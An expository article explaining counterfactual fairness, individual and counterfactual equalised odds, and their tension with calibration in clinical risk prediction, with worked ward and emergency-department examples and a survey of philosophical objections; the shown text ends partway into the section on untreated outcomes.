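# Counterfactual fairness and equalised counterfactual odds in clinical prediction: definitions, estimation and the conflict with calibration

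## Risk scores, group fairness and counterfactuals: the concepts needed

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual equalised odds are mathematical criteria for judging whether a predictive model treats groups of people fairly. Both rely on hypothetical scenarios. Checking counterfactual fairness requires working out what the model would have predicted about a person had that person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Counterfactual equalised odds depends on what would have happened to the person without the intervention that the prediction helps to guide. Computer scientists and statisticians developed both ideas in the late 2010s, largely with lending, policing and child welfare in mind, and researchers have since applied them to medicine. There they conflict with calibration, the long-standing requirement that among patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome.

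### From risk score to treatment

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will have a later outcome, using information such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. Doctors use these models to judge who is likely to fall ill, who might need extra monitoring and who should get a treatment (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*). One widely used model is the Deterioration Index, made by the hospital record software company Epic. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of this model that covered more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients in eight hospitals in the American Midwest. The evaluators counted patients as deteriorating if they needed mechanical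 ventilation, moved to intensive care or died.

The model outputs a risk score, R, between 0 and 1. A hospital or clinical guideline sets a threshold, and the patient gets a flag (S = 1) if the score reaches it and no flag (S = 0) otherwise. For cardiovascular disease, guidelines recommend starting interventions at fixed risks of 7.5% and 20%. For type 2 diabetes, one study described by Matos and colleagues used a risk of 15% as the threshold for referring people to a lifestyle programme. A clinician weighs the flag with other information before deciding on treatment. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, point out that too low a score can leave a latent disease unmanaged until it causes an unexpected crisis, while too high a score exposes the patient to the expense and side effects of unnecessary treatment.

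A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients illustrates the usual measures of error. A model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within two days, and staff have set the threshold at 15%. The model gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Risk score R | Flag S | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
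| 20% | 1 | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 30% | 1 | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The *base rate* is the share of patients who have the outcome, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the outcome who were flagged, 180 of 900, or 20%. The *false negative rate* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model missed, 40 of 100, or 40%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Of the 240 flagged patients, 60 deteriorated, or 25%. This last figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Although the model flags only 20% of the patients who stay well, they make up 75% of all flagged patients.

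*Calibration* concerns the scores themselves. This model is calibrated because the share of patients who deteriorated equals the score in every row. For instance, 36 of the 120 patients with a score of 30% deteriorated, as did 36 of the 720 with a score of 5%. Moving the threshold changes all the error rates but does not affect calibration. If the staff raised the threshold to 25%, only the patients in the 30% row would still be flagged. The false positive rate would fall to about 9%, while the false negative rate would rise to 64% and the positive predictive value to 30%. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would be calibrated for the ward as a whole, but it would not help staff tell which patients were at higher risk.

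### Three criteria for comparing groups

A risk score can perform well on a ward overall but poorly for some of its patients. Fairness criteria therefore compare groups defined by a *sensitive attribute*, A, such as race, sex or age. The published version of the Matos review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, lists 63 such criteria from 42 studies, but most of the argument concerns three. Suppose that 600 of the ward's patients belong to group 0 and 400 to group 1.

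*Demographic parity* holds when the model flags the same share of each group:

P(S = 1 | A = 0) = P(S = 1 | A = 1).

The model flags 24% of the ward, so demographic parity would mean 144 flags in group 0 and 96 in group 1. The criterion ignores who actually deteriorated, which is useful when the recorded outcome is itself suspect. Matos and colleagues give the example of an American model, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that predicted patients' future health needs from their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were low relative to their needs, and the model underestimated those needs. Checking the model against recorded costs would have missed the problem, but comparing how often it selected each group might have revealed it. Demographic parity thus protects patients from being passed over because past neglect has distorted the data. However, some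 diseases really are more common in some groups, and Pfohl and colleagues object that parity then rules out even a model that makes no mistakes. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, add that enforcing parity may stop a model from using clinically relevant characteristics and make it worse for every group.

*Equalised odds* does take the outcome, Y, into account (Y = 1 if the patient deteriorated, Y = 0 if not). It requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group:

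P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In the ward, the rates of 20% and 40% would have to hold in group 0 and in group 1 separately. Xu and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an intensive care alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert must catch sepsis equally often in Black and white patients who develop it, and raise false alarms equally often in those who do not. This protects sick patients whom the model would otherwise be more likely to miss because of their group, and well patients who would otherwise be more likely to get needless treatment. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, associate the criterion with the perspective of the people being assessed, because it compares people with the same outcome. A model that predicts every outcome correctly meets the criterion.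 Matos and colleagues prefer to see the two error rates side by side and advise against merging them into one fairness figure, which is hard to interpret.

*Calibration within groups* applies the row-by-row check from the ward to each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and each group a.

Calibration within groups protects patients from a score that means different things for different groups. If a cardiovascular model underestimated risk for women, some women whose true risk was above the guideline's 7.5% treatment threshold would score below it and go without treatment that men at the same risk received. Mitchell and colleagues connect this kind of criterion with the clinician's perspective, since the clinician knows the score but not the outcome when making the decision. They also note that calibration within groups is often achieved without special effort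 if the data are plentiful and representative and the model is flexible enough.

When the model's output is only a flag, the corresponding criterion is *predictive parity*: flagged patients have the outcome equally often in each group, and so do unflagged patients. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for s = 0 and s = 1.

In the ward example, predictive parity would require 25% of flagged patients and about 5% of unflagged patients to deteriorate in each group. Usage varies, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applies the term only to the condition on flagged patients. She also warns that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity after thresholding. For example, if every flagged patient had a score of 20% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, the scores could be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a flag would mean a 20% risk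 in group 0 and a 30% risk in group 1.

Many papers use the more general names independence for demographic parity, separation for equalised odds, and sufficiency for the family of criteria that includes calibration and predictive parity. Except in special cases, no model can satisfy two of these three criteria at once, so a hospital that insists on one usually gives up part of another.

### Causal graphs, structural equations and potential outcomes

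All the criteria so far can be computed from a table of scores, groups and outcomes. Counterfactual criteria also need assumptions about what causes what. Matos and colleagues left causal notions of fairness out of their review for this reason.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, use the example of a patient with a serious disease. Age influences the severity of the disease, and both severity and treatment influence survival. In most hospitals severity also influences treatment, because doctors treat the sickest patients first. This makes severity a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and survival. Treated patients may die more often than untreated ones only because they were sicker to begin with, which can make a good drug look harmful.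 For their experiments with hospital records, Pfohl and colleagues assume a much coarser graph, in which the patient's group A and unobserved background factors U together produce both the patient's record X and the outcome Y.

A graph shows which variables matter to which, and leaves open by how much. A *structural causal model* supplies the missing part. In the version that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use in *Counterfactual Fairness*, it consists of the background factors, the observable variables and one equation for each observable variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background factors. Take an invented emergency department in which patients of group 1 wait three hours longer than patients of group 0, and in which each hour of waiting adds a point to the severity of their illness:

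hours waited = 2 + 3A + U₁

severity = hours waited + U₂

A patient in group 1 waited six hours and arrived on the ward with a severity of 8. The equations imply that U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 2. To work out what would have happened if the patient had belonged to group 0, we keep those two values, set A to 0 and solve the equations again. The wait becomes three hours and the severity 5, so a risk score that rises with severity would also have been lower. In realistic models, the patient's record only narrows the background factors to a range of likely values, so the answer is a probability distribution. The answer is also only as accurate as the equations, which are assumed. Kusner and colleagues call specifying them a strong assumption, and Pfohl and colleagues add that we generally cannot learn the causal structure behind them from hospital data alone.

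*Potential outcomes* offer a sparser language for the same kind of question. Let D = 1 if the patient receives the treatment under study and D = 0 if not. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it, and the hospital records one of them:

Y = Y¹ if D = 1, and Y = Y⁰ if D = 0.

Suppose a patient on the ward has a score of 30%, gets antibiotics that evening and recovers. The record shows Y = 0, but no record can show Y⁰, the outcome the patient would have had without treatment. This is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also casts doubt on the ward's error rates. The table counts this patient among the 180 false positives, but if the antibiotics prevented the deterioration, the flag was right. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) therefore hold that a risk score should predict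 the untreated outcome wherever doing nothing is the natural baseline.

Carey and Wu describe the structural causal model and potential outcomes frameworks as logically equivalent, but note that one can derive potential outcomes from a structural causal model and not the reverse, because the structural equations contain more assumptions.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The emergency department and antibiotics examples both involve counterfactual reasoning, but the imagined change is to the patient's group in the first and to the treatment in the second. Fairness researchers use "counterfactual" for both, and Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sort causal definitions of fairness into two families by this distinction. Coston and colleagues explain the difference in terms of an experiment. When the imagined change is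 to the group, group membership serves as the treatment and the model's decision as the outcome. When the change is to the treatment, the treatment is an actual medical decision and the outcome is what later happens to the patient.

Criteria from the two families can have similar names. The "individual equalised counterfactual odds" of Pfohl and colleagues changes the patient's group, and its definition does not involve treatment. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, use "counterfactual equalised odds", which changes the treatment and leaves everyone in their own group.

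| Criterion | Imagined change | What must match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Group, A | The patient's predictions in the actual and the other group | Kusner and colleagues |
| Individual equalised counterfactual odds | Group, A | The same predictions, but only where the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups | Pfohl and colleagues |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Treatment, D | The groups' error rates, judged against Y⁰ | Coston and colleagues; Mishler and colleagues |

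A model can satisfy a criterion from one family and violate one from the other. For example, a model that predicted every patient's untreated outcome perfectly would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy counterfactual equalised odds. But if longer waits had made some patients in group 1 sicker, and those patients would have stayed well in group 0, the model would have given them different predictions in group 0 and would therefore fail counterfactual fairness.

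The two changes also differ in how clearly they are defined. A doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, but researchers disagree about what it would mean to change a patient's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the statisticians' maxim "no causation without manipulation". Some researchers avoid this difficulty by changing only how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, for instance through the name on a job application. Mitchell and colleagues report that the computer scientist Judea Pearl accepts counterfactuals such as "if they had been white" even when no one specifies how they would come about, whereas the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins accept only those that correspond to a well-defined intervention.

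Papers also use different symbols. Chouldechova, for example, writes R for the group and S for the score. Coston and colleagues use T for the treatment, while Pfohl and colleagues use it for the threshold. The table below gives one set of symbols for all the papers.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The patient's group | Sex, race or age band |
| X | The patient's record | Diagnoses, laboratory results, hours waited |
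| U | Unobserved background factors | Anything relevant that nobody wrote down |
| D | The treatment | Antibiotics given (1) or not (0) |
| Y | The observed outcome | Deteriorated (1) or not (0) under the care actually given |
| Y⁰ | The untreated outcome | Would have deteriorated without antibiotics (1) or not (0) |
| R | The risk score | 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% |
| S | The flag | Score of at least 15% (1) or below it (0) |

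## Criteria that change the patient's group

Counterfactual fairness applies to one patient at a time. Suppose a patient has the record x and belongs to group a, and write R(a′) for the score that the model would have given this patient in another group, a′. Kusner and colleagues call the model counterfactually fair if, for every such patient, every score r and every other group a′,

P(R(a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | X = x, A = a).

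The letter in parentheses is the imagined group. It has nothing to do with the superscript in Y⁰, which marks a change of treatment.

Both sides of the formula describe the same person, who has record x and actually belongs to group a. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reprint the formula with A = a′ as the condition on the right-hand side. This changed version compares that person with other people who have the same record but actually belong to the other group.

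The formula uses probabilities because the record usually leaves U uncertain. But the model calculates an ordinary clinical score from the record, so the left-hand side, the score in the patient's actual group, is a single known number. The right-hand side must equal that number for every value of U consistent with the record.

### The three steps

To find R(a′), Kusner and colleagues use a procedure from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The emergency department from the previous section can serve as an example, with a score added to its two equations:

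hours waited = 2 + 3A + U₁

severity = hours waited + U₂

R = 2.5% × severity

The patient in that example, who belongs to group 1, waited six hours and has a severity of 8, gets a score of 20%.

1. *Infer the background factors from the record* (Pearl's term is abduction). As before, U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 2.
2. *Set A to another value* (action). Here A becomes 0, and the other equations stay as they are.
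3. *Recompute everything that follows from A* (prediction). The wait falls to three hours and the severity to 5, which lowers the score to 12.5%.

At the ward's 15% threshold, the model flags the patient in group 1 but would not have flagged the same patient in group 0, so it is not counterfactually fair.

In the third step, the patient's record changes along with the group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with university admissions. If a female applicant had been male, her entrance exam score might have been different, because she might have faced different barriers in her education.

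The three steps can therefore give a very different answer from a comparison of patients with matching records. Suppose a second patient, from group 0, also waited six hours and has a severity of 8. This patient's U₁ is 4, compared with 1 for the first patient, because something other than group membership caused the long wait. The score R = 2.5% × (2 + U₁ + U₂) is counterfactually fair because it depends only on the background factors, which do not change with the group. Yet it gives the first patient 12.5% and the second 20%, although they are equally ill. Kusner and colleagues discuss this consequence and see no contradiction, since the matched comparison is between two people and the criterion concerns one.

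The answer also depends on equations that no data can fully check. Suppose a trial could assign people to groups at random, and a model then flagged half of each group. The group might have made no difference to anyone, or everyone might have received the opposite result in the other group, with the gains and losses cancelling out. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example of the second kind. The trial results would be the same in both cases. This is why Kusner and colleagues reject criteria based only on the group's average effect, and why they describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

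### Why deleting the group is not enough

Removing A from a model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, can fail to stop the model from discriminating. The emergency department score, for example, uses only severity, but the longer wait affects severity.

Kusner and colleagues prove that in some situations deleting A creates unfairness, and restoring it removes the unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone will overcharge them.

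The medical equivalent would be a blood marker, X, that rises with the severity of a disease, U, but also reads four points higher in group 1 for harmless reasons:

X = 4A + U

true risk = 10% + 2% × U

Let half of the patients belong to each group, and let U have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in both. A linear regression that predicts risk from the marker alone gives

R = 8% + 1% × X.

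Each point of disease severity adds 2 percentage points of risk, but the regression adds only 1 percentage point for each point of the marker, because half of the marker's variance comes from the harmless group difference. A patient in group 1 with U = 4 has a marker of 8 and a score of 16%, which is enough for a flag. In group 0, the same patient would have had a marker of 4, a score of 12% and no flag. The patient's true risk is 18% in either group.

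If the regression can also use A, it finds

R = 10% + 2% × X − 8% × A.

The patient's score is now 10 + 16 − 8 = 18%. In group 0 it would have been 10 + 8 = 18%. The term for A cancels the harmless difference in the marker, so the model becomes counterfactually fair and more accurate.

This repair works only because the group has no effect on the risk. In the emergency department, longer waits make patients in group 1 sicker, and a regression that predicts their outcomes well will reproduce that effect whether or not A is an input. Kusner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two other examples, one about policing and one about success after university.

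### Building a model on what the group does not affect

One simple way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to calculate the score only from variables that are not descendants of A. The *descendants* of A are the variables that one can reach by following arrows from A in the causal graph. In the emergency department, these are hours waited and severity. Setting A to another value changes only its descendants, so every other variable keeps its value after the third step, and a score calculated only from those variables stays the same.

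The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The blood marker is a descendant of A, and the second regression used it without harm because the two effects of A cancelled. But this cancellation is a special case, and Kusner and colleagues recommend using only non-descendants of A as the most straightforward approach.

The difficulty is that hospital records contain few of them. If race affects where people live, how they work and how doctors treat them, almost every entry in the record is a descendant of race. In the graph that Pfohl and colleagues assume, the entire record is. What remains is the background factors, which nobody recorded. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption for dealing with this:

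- At the first level, the model uses only recorded non-descendants. This requires the fewest assumptions and often leaves almost nothing to predict from.
- At the second, researchers postulate a hidden factor with a meaning, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate its likely values from the record.
- At the third, they assume that each variable is the sum of a part explained by its causes and a leftover part. The leftover becomes an input. In the emergency department, U₁ = hours waited − 2 − 3A is such a leftover.

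The third level needs A for the calculation, so a counterfactually fair model may have to know the patient's group.

Kusner and colleagues tried the second and third levels on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, an entrance exam and earlier grades. They judged that race and sex influenced all the academic measures, so they could not use the first level. The model with all the inputs had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894, and the two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, a modest loss of accuracy. When the researchers simulated the same students with a different race, the full model's predictions shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted by less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had hardly any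 effect on earlier grades and exam scores in the fitted causal model. The fairness result depends on that causal model, which the researchers assumed to be true and used to simulate the students, so the experiment could not reveal whether the model was wrong.

There is also a loophole for causes of A that are not on the list of sensitive attributes. They are non-descendants of A, so the model may use them. A mother's race, for instance, influences her child's race. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's race then belongs on the list as well.

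### Forbidding only some routes

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the group as unfair, which is sometimes too strict. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Clinton Castro. A company needs an employee who speaks fluent Spanish and gives applicants a language test. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails. He would have passed had he been Hispanic, so the test is not counterfactually fair, but few people would call it unfair to him.

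Medicine offers similar cases. Some differences between groups come from biology and others from worse care, and a doctor may want a score to reflect the first kind only. Suppose that a gene variant found throughout group 1 adds two points to the severity of the illness:

severity = hours waited + 2A + U₂

The patient who waited six hours and has a severity of 8 now has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. The group influences severity by two routes, waiting and the gene. *Path-specific* counterfactual fairness forbids some routes and permits others. To apply it, we set A to 0 along the forbidden routes and leave it at 1 along the rest.

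| Scenario | Hours waited | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual patient, in group 1 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| Group 0 along every route | 3 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Group 0 along the waiting route only | 3 | 5 | 12.5% |

Loftus and colleagues write this kind of criterion with one counterfactual nested inside another. For the emergency department, it becomes

P(R(a′, severity(a, hours(a′))) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a, severity(a, hours(a))) = r | X = x, A = a).

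The left-hand side is best read from the inside out. The patient waits as long as they would have in group a′. Their severity depends on that wait and on the genes of their real group, a. The model calculates a score from this severity, and if it also takes the group as a direct input, that input is a′. If we forbid every route, the criterion becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, show how to build a model that satisfies the criterion. When all the equations are linear, the effect along a route is the product of the numbers on its arrows. In the emergency department, belonging to group 1 adds three hours, each hour adds one point of severity, and each point adds 2.5% to the score, so the forbidden effect is 3 × 1 × 2.5% = 7.5%. Subtracting it from the patient's 20% leaves 12.5%, as in the last row of the table. Chiappa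 and Gillam prefer this correction to an earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser, which averages over every variable on a forbidden route and so discards the patient's own wait and severity, including the parts unrelated to the group. For equations that are not linear, they use neural networks to estimate the corrected values. But if an unrecorded factor influences several of the variables, simple methods such as regression may not be able to separate the routes' effects.

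Someone still has to decide which routes are acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine this. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to Loftus and colleagues, the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam say that gender's effect on admission through the choice of department is not unfair. The statisticians who first analysed the data were less comfortable with that route, writing that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A hospital has to make the same kind of decision when a group has more diabetes partly because of genes and partly because of poverty.

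### Individual equalised counterfactual odds

Path-specific fairness relaxes the criterion according to how the group affects the prediction. Pfohl and colleagues relax it according to what would happen to the patient. Their reasoning begins with the benefit that a patient can expect from a model, which they assume to be

1 − c₀ × P(S = 1 | Y = 0) × P(Y = 0 | X = x, A = a) − c₁ × P(S = 0 | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

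Here c₀ is the benefit lost to a false alarm and c₁ the benefit lost to a missed case. On the ward described earlier, the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate 40%. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.8, a patient with a 30% risk has an expected benefit of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.89. A model that made no errors would raise this to 1, the maximum.

On this assumption, equalised odds has a clear justification. It gives patients who stay well the same average benefit in every group, and does the same for those who deteriorate. But averages can conceal unfairness to individuals. Pfohl and colleagues want to guarantee that no individual gets less benefit than they would have had in another group.

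Counterfactual fairness provides that guarantee only if a flag is equally welcome whatever the outcome. A loan offer may come close to this, since most applicants want one. A flag on a hospital ward does not, because a patient who is going to stay well gains nothing from extra treatment. If changing the group would change the outcome, then the most beneficial prediction changes too. Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose *individual equalised counterfactual odds*, which they write for the yes/no prediction:

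P(S(a) = s | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a).

Y(a′) is the outcome the patient would have had in group a′. The equation must hold for every record, every outcome y and every pair of groups.

This formula does not quite match their explanation of it, which requires the same prediction if the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups. Their training method matches the explanation, because it penalises a difference between the two scores only when the two outcomes agree. But the formula conditions the left-hand side on the outcome in the actual group and the right-hand side on the outcome in the other group. Someone who would deteriorate only in group a therefore counts under y = 1 on the left and y = 0 on the right.

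The discrepancy can change the criterion. The model calculates the actual flag from the record, so the left-hand side is the same for y = 0 and y = 1, and the right-hand side must be too. If the record leaves both outcomes possible in each group, the formula therefore requires the same flag in every case, which is counterfactual fairness again. Only the version in words gives the looser criterion needed for the argument about benefit.

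The original emergency department patient, without the gene variant, shows how much looser the criterion of Pfohl and colleagues is than counterfactual fairness. The patient's severity is 8 in group 1 and would have been 5 in group 0, so the model flags the patient only in group 1. Suppose this patient deteriorates only if severity exceeds 6. Then the patient deteriorates in group 1 but would have stayed well in group 0, so both predictions are correct. Counterfactual fairness rules them out because they differ, while the looser criterion permits them because the outcomes differ too.

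Now suppose the patient can tolerate a severity of only 4. The patient would deteriorate in either group, but the model would miss this in group 0. The criterion now requires the same flag in both groups, so the model fails. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would always pass, as it would under ordinary equalised odds.

The argument depends on its account of benefit, which Pfohl and colleagues call an oversimplification. That account leaves out patients' preferences, the limited number of people a hospital can treat, and differences in how well patients respond to treatment. It also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. If past discrimination distorted the record, predicting the recorded outcome more accurately could do further harm.

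### Does "the same patient with another race" mean anything?

All of these criteria require imagining the same patient with nothing changed except the group and whatever follows from it. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that this makes sense for race or sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, focus on modularity, the assumption that one can change a single equation in a causal model and leave the others as they are. The second of Pearl's three steps does this. They argue that modularity fails when the supposed effects of a category are part of what the category is. In their main analogy, a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to belief in the resurrection of Christ. But these practices and beliefs are much of what Catholicism consists of, rather than effects of a separate property of being Catholic,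 and a researcher who deleted them all would have no religion left to study. They also give the example of a water molecule, which is no longer water if a hydrogen atom is removed.

The emergency department equations are open to this objection because they treat the three extra hours as an effect of belonging to group 1. If being treated worse by institutions is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a given society, then the wait is part of belonging to group 1 rather than a separate effect of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers first diagram what makes up the category and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. Their argument concerns social status, so it does not obviously apply to narrower biological claims, such as the effect of a hormone on a laboratory result.

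Kasirzadeh and Smart approach the problem through three theories of race. The first holds that races are biological kinds, which they regard as scientifically outdated. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Social constructionists hold that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping because it helps people fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that, on this view, one can vary race separately from the injustice. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may work only with the biological theory, which most supporters of counterfactual fairness would presumably reject.

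Their second worry is which imaginary world to use. A patient could have belonged to another group in countless ways, and different choices give different answers. They offer a checklist of ten kinds of assumption for researchers to state in advance, rather than asking them to abandon counterfactuals altogether. The checklist includes what researchers take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

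Kusner and colleagues had already replied to objections of this sort. They see a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make all of them at once. One such change is altering the name on a job application, as in the experiments mentioned earlier. Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded, because they think researchers must say what race is before they can say what a perception of race is.

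Loi and colleagues reply differently to the objection that race is essential to a person, so that nobody could have belonged to another race and still been the same individual. They think this puzzle can be set aside. To find out whether an employer discriminated against Frank, who is Jewish, we can ask how the employer would treat people who are not Jewish but share the features of Frank's that do not result from his being Jewish. We need not imagine a non-Jewish Frank. Loftus and colleagues similarly allow the counterfactual to be read as a comparison between two hypothetical people with the same background factors.

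This deals well with the puzzle about identity but leaves Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection largely intact. Researchers still have to separate the features that result from group membership from those that do not, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the line can be drawn in this way. The path-specific version is in a better position. With it, researchers can ask what a patient's severity would have been after a three-hour wait, and a hospital can change how long patients wait. The more precisely researchers can specify the treatment they mean, the less they need a general theory of race. The objection still seems to me unanswered when the counterfactual concerns race as a whole, acting through an entire life.

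Loi and colleagues also claim less for the criterion than Kusner and colleagues did. They argue that a difference between the actual and counterfactual treatment is necessary but not sufficient for wrongful discrimination. For example, if a company introduced machinery that only workers at least 1.75 metres tall could operate, many women would lose their jobs, and most of them would have been more likely to keep their jobs had they been men. The decision might still be justified overall if new safety rules required the machinery and there was no alternative.

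### Patients who are sicker because of past disadvantage

The other main objection is that even if the counterfactuals make sense, using them can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school uses a model to predict who will fail so that it can assign tutors. If the model treats her as though she had been male all along, it may predict that she will pass, and she would not get a tutor. Coston and colleagues say that the school must give her one to make up for the earlier discrimination.

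The same thing happens in the emergency department. The counterfactually fair score based on U₁ and U₂ gives the patient in group 1 a risk of 12.5%, below the threshold for a flag, even though the patient has a severity of 8, not 5. The hospital made this patient wait, which made the illness worse, and the score leaves out the added severity. Coston and colleagues also object on practical grounds that, without a complete causal model, the criterion may prevent a predictive model from using important information such as a person's history. In fields like child welfare, nobody knows enough to specify a complete causal model.

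The force of the objection depends on what a high score leads to. In lending, the criterion usually favours disadvantaged applicants. If discrimination by customers makes a woman's business more likely to fail, ignoring that effect helps her get a loan. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that banks might consider this unfair to them, but suggest that such loans could help more women's businesses succeed and gradually weaken the discrimination. When a high score brings a patient help, ignoring the effect of discrimination takes help away, which harms the patient rather than a bank.

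One possible reply is that the criterion only requires a patient's score to be the same in either group. A hospital could therefore score everyone as though they had belonged to group 1 instead of the better-treated group, using R = 2.5% × (5 + U₁ + U₂). The patient who waited six hours would then get 20%, which reflects their actual severity of 8. But a patient in group 0 with the same background factors would also get 20%, despite a severity of only 5. This choice avoids denying help to patients in group 1 but causes false alarms in group 0. No choice of baseline makes the score match both patients' severity. A later section discusses what this means for calibration.

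Nilforoshan and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such drawbacks. They study decision rules, using college admissions as their main example. They prove that a rule satisfying any of the common causal definitions of fairness is almost always worse than some unconstrained rule for everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, however they weigh the two. The college would end up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had. Under one prominent definition, the only rules that qualify admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. These results concern decisions about a fixed number of places, so they do not apply directly to a risk score that a doctor weighs with other information. They do suggest that a hospital that wants to help a disadvantaged group would often do better to pursue that aim directly.

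The objection from Coston and colleagues largely does not apply to the criterion of Pfohl and colleagues. If the long wait is what makes the patient deteriorate, the outcomes in the two groups differ, and the criterion allows the model to flag the patient on the basis of the actual illness. If the patient would have deteriorated anyway, the criterion requires the same flag in both groups, and a model that predicts well will raise it in both. But the criterion is harder to apply, because the hospital must work out what the patient's record and score would have been in the other group and also estimate whether the patient would have deteriorated there, which no one can observe.

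## Criteria that compare predictions with the untreated outcome

Counterfactual equalised odds and related criteria apply the usual fairness definitions to a risk score, but replace the observed outcome, Y, with Y⁰, the outcome each patient would have without treatment.

### Why observed outcomes mislead

In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat those at low risk at home. One algorithm predicted a low risk for patients with asthma. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk assessment* that so few of these patients died because they had often received effective intensive care. Sending them home because of their low scores would have deprived them of that care. The paper also criticises QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding who should start taking statins. Its developers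 ignored statins that people began during follow-up, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

A model trained on observed outcomes estimates a mixture of two risks:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, D = 0) + P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y¹ = 1 | X, D = 1).

Two groups of patients may each have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 15% risk with it. If doctors treat two thirds of the first group and a fifth of the second, 20% of the first group and 27% of the second will deteriorate. A model trained on these outcomes will give the first group lower scores, although both groups need treatment equally. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, point out that this distortion is worst for groups that receive the treatment more often or benefit from it more.

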